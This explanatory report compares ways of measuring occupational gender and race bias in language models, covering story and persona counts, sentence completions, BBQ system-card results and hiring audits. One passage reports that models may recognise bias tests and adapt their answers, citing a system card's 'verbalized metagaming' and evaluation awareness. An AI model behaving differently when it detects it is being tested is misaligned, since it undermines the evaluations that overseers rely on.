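The ranking of jobs is unchanged, but the gap between carpenters and doctors grows from 35 points to 54. On Lum and colleagues' scale, the skew moves from 0.10, slightly male, to −0.19, while neutrality hardly changes (0.63 before, 0.67 after). Readers would therefore see a large change if a report gave only the overall share of women, and no change if it gave only the ranking.

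Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found this pattern in ten post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each of 106 jobs, they asked each model 75 times for the opening of a story about a named character with that job, and inferred the character's gender from the name. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 jobs and men in five.

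The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the jobs with official US figures and with a 2003 set of ratings in which people judged how male or female each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings. For the smallest Gemma 2 model, Kendall's tau was 0.74 with the ratings and 0.66 with the official figures. For GPT-4o, it was 0.57 and 0.54. Some of the difference may come from the official categories being broader. "Writer" and "author" have separate ratings but share one official figure, so the official data can't rank them against each other. Kotek and colleagues also found that models' choices for ambiguous pronouns matched people's perceptions more closely than they matched job statistics.

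GPT-2's completions had a tau of 0.628 with the US workforce, and the values for Chen and colleagues' ten models ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. The two studies used different jobs and years, but the comparison suggests that old completions and newer stories can rank jobs fairly similarly by share of women while differing in how many women they include.

The cause of the increase in women is less certain. Chen and colleagues suspect post-training, because the largest GPT-2 made 82% of its main characters men. But GPT-2 and GPT-4o also differ in size and training text, and GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow a request for a story. Base models, which have had no post-training, also differ from one another. The base version of OLMo 7B leaned towards men in Thaler and colleagues' study, while the base version of OLMo 3 leaned towards women.

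### One gender per job

The percentages from a post-trained model can also be less informative than GPT-2's. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of US workers in 41 jobs. Each profile had fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They requested 10,000 profiles per job from each model, except DeepSeek, which supplied 1,000. (That makes about 1.27 million, although the paper gives the total as over 1.5 million.)

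For a typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral assigned every worker the same gender, GPT-4 assigned 99% the same gender, and Gemini 89%. The researchers also measured the gender mix with entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two genders and 0 when everyone has the same gender. The average entropy was 0.66 for the real workforce, about what a split of 83 to 17 would give. It was between 0.15 and 0.30 for three of the models and 0.45 for Gemini.

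When nearly every answer is the same, a researcher learns little more from thousands of samples than from one. A model with a slight lean that training has sharpened and a model with a strong association can both give the same answer 100% of the time. To distinguish them, the researcher would have to read the probabilities, where the company allows it, or vary the prompt until the answer changes.

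In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model assigned most workers the opposite gender from the real majority. In 20 of those 27, it made most workers women in a job where most are men. Women are 23% of US chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the official data.

The study's estimate of the overall shift is harder to use because its results conflict. A regression that pools the models puts women's share 6.1 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Separate estimates put it above the workforce share for GPT-4 (by 10.7 points), DeepSeek (9.1) and Mistral (6.9), and only Gemini's is lower (7.6 points below). The paper also says that women are modestly overrepresented on average. The concentration results are more reliable because they are simple shares.

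Race followed a different pattern from gender, so a probe that covered only gender would have missed it. Averaged over jobs and models, White workers were underrepresented by about 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic and Asian workers were overrepresented by 17 and 12. Gemini's mix of races was about as varied as the real one on average, but 99.9% of the housekeepers it generated were Hispanic.

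Different parts of the same profile could also lead to different conclusions. The models separated men and women sharply by job, but showed almost no bias in pay within the jobs for which they produced both, between 11 and 24 per model. Three of the models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, and Gemini's gap was $750. In the US figures for 25 of the jobs, men typically earned $7,592 a year more than women.

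### How a model describes a worker

Even a perfect count of jobs and genders does not measure what the model writes next. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) studied how nine open models, including both base and instruction-tuned models, continued sentences that gave a worker's job and gender together, such as "they are a kitchen helper and they are". Two annotators labelled 4,500 completions in English and Italian.

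One label recorded whether the model kept the worker's gender. In English, only 0.33% of completions changed it, compared with 36.6% in Italian. The models never changed a man's gender, and most changes turned a woman or a person of unstated gender into a man. Italian marks gender on most job titles, so a lawyer is "avvocato" or "avvocata", and the researchers also used a recent neutral spelling, "avvocat*". This gave the models many more chances to make a mistake than in English. The researchers' standard was also strict enough to count "she aspires to be a foreman" as an error, because the female form is "forewoman".

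Another label separated agentic language, which stresses ambition and competence, from communal language, which stresses warmth and getting along with others. Communal language dominated the completions about women in almost all the models. In English, the instruction-tuned versions tended to use more agentic language about women than the base versions did, but in most cases they also used more communal language. In Italian, the instruction-tuned versions used less agentic language about women than the base versions. The researchers suspect that developers concentrate their alignment work on English.

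Instruction tuning also changed the models' vocabulary. Words for family roles, such as "mother", were among the most distinctive in several base models' English completions about women, but they dropped out of the top ten in most of the tuned versions. Physical appearance came up in 4% of English completions about women and 1% of those about men.

These findings all came from sentence completions, so the method can still reveal bias in instruction-tuned models. *Causally Testing Gender Bias in LLMs* (2025), which introduces the OccuGender benchmark, likewise reports substantial occupational bias in Llama and Mistral models, including instruction-tuned versions. But the results for one language or kind of bias were a poor predictor of the results for another.

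### The bias tests that developers report

Developers usually describe how they tested a new model in a system card. In one that Anthropic published in June 2026, the section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). None of these involves counting the jobs that a model gives to men and women. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had similar results on bias and integrity to its earlier models. Google also used BBQ to test its PaLM 2 models.

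BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions about people. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's guide, the model has to say whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model that picks the grandfather is probably relying on a stereotype about age. GPT-4o mini got 76.6% of 3,680 such questions right when the institute tested it in July 2025.

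That accuracy figure alone doesn't measure bias. BBQ also contains questions whose text does supply the answer, and a model that replies "can't be determined" to those is marked wrong without having stereotyped anyone. Measuring bias requires knowing how many of the wrong answers followed a stereotype and how many went against it.

Lum and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed boy or girl is better at maths. The test can also miss bias that appears elsewhere. In Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-4 did almost perfectly on such questions but still made stereotyped decisions about who should do what.

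A model might also do well on a bias test because it recognises the test. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer stories. They argue that a choice between named candidates, or a sentence with a suspiciously ambiguous pronoun, may reveal what the researcher is looking for and let the model adapt, but they did not test this.

There is evidence, though not from bias tests, that current models take account of being tested. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI discusses what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward its answer. OpenAI also lists the model's awareness of evaluations as one reason for caution about its alignment results.

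The evidence more directly related to bias has possible explanations other than a model recognizing that it is being tested. WinoBias may have been in a model's training data, which would improve its answers even if it didn't recognize the test. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender in a prompt changed the pronouns a model used, but the mention also changed the question.

A cleaner experiment would keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test, for example by putting the same hiring question in a research questionnaire and in an ordinary office email. Such signs could affect the results of completion probes, because "The woman works as a" has appeared in published bias research since 2019 and few people would type it for any other purpose. A request for a story is less conspicuous, although the instruction in Gadhia and colleagues' prompt to fill in details such as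 "name, gender, ethnicity" is also a sign of a test.

### Decisions about applicants

Employers mostly care about decisions, which a hiring audit measures directly. The researcher gives the model applications that differ only in name or stated gender and compares how often each version succeeds. If the model accepts 60% of applications with men's names and 50% of otherwise identical ones with women's names, the ten-point gap is the measured bias. The audit needs no labour-market baseline, because equivalent applications should have equal chances whatever the makeup of the workforce.

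Published audits disagree about which group benefits. According to Chen and colleagues, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) had models pick the best candidate for 40 jobs from lists of names and found a preference for White men's names. An and colleagues (2024) found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, especially men. According to Gadhia and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how commercial models ranked CVs and found that women did better across several industries.

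The different designs may explain part of the disagreement. A list of names gives the model little to use except what the names suggest, while a CV contains qualifications. The number of candidates also matters. Marcuzzi and colleagues found a gender gap in Llama 3.1 70B that nearly vanished when the model considered one person at a time, so an audit that makes a model choose between candidates would be a poor guide to a system that scores each applicant separately.

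There is no strong reason to expect a completion count to predict these decisions. When a model writes a story about an engineer, it has to choose a gender, and the choice reflects its learned habits. When it reads an engineer's CV, the gender is already stated or is irrelevant, and the model has to judge whether the person is suitable. A model could make 78% of its fictional engineers women, as Gemini did, and still treat real applicants equally. It could also prefer male applicants, if it has learned to put women in stories without learning to rate their applications as highly as men's.

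A completion probe could also miss hiring bias, since a model that writes evenly balanced stories might still mark down applicants with Hispanic names. None of these audits, as Chen's and Gadhia's teams describe them, compared hiring decisions with completions from the same models. Lum and colleagues' comparison covered only stories, personas and language exercises, not hiring decisions. To find out whether completion probes predict hiring bias, someone would have to run a completion probe and a hiring audit on a few dozen models and check whether those with the most lopsided completions also treat matched applicants most unequally.
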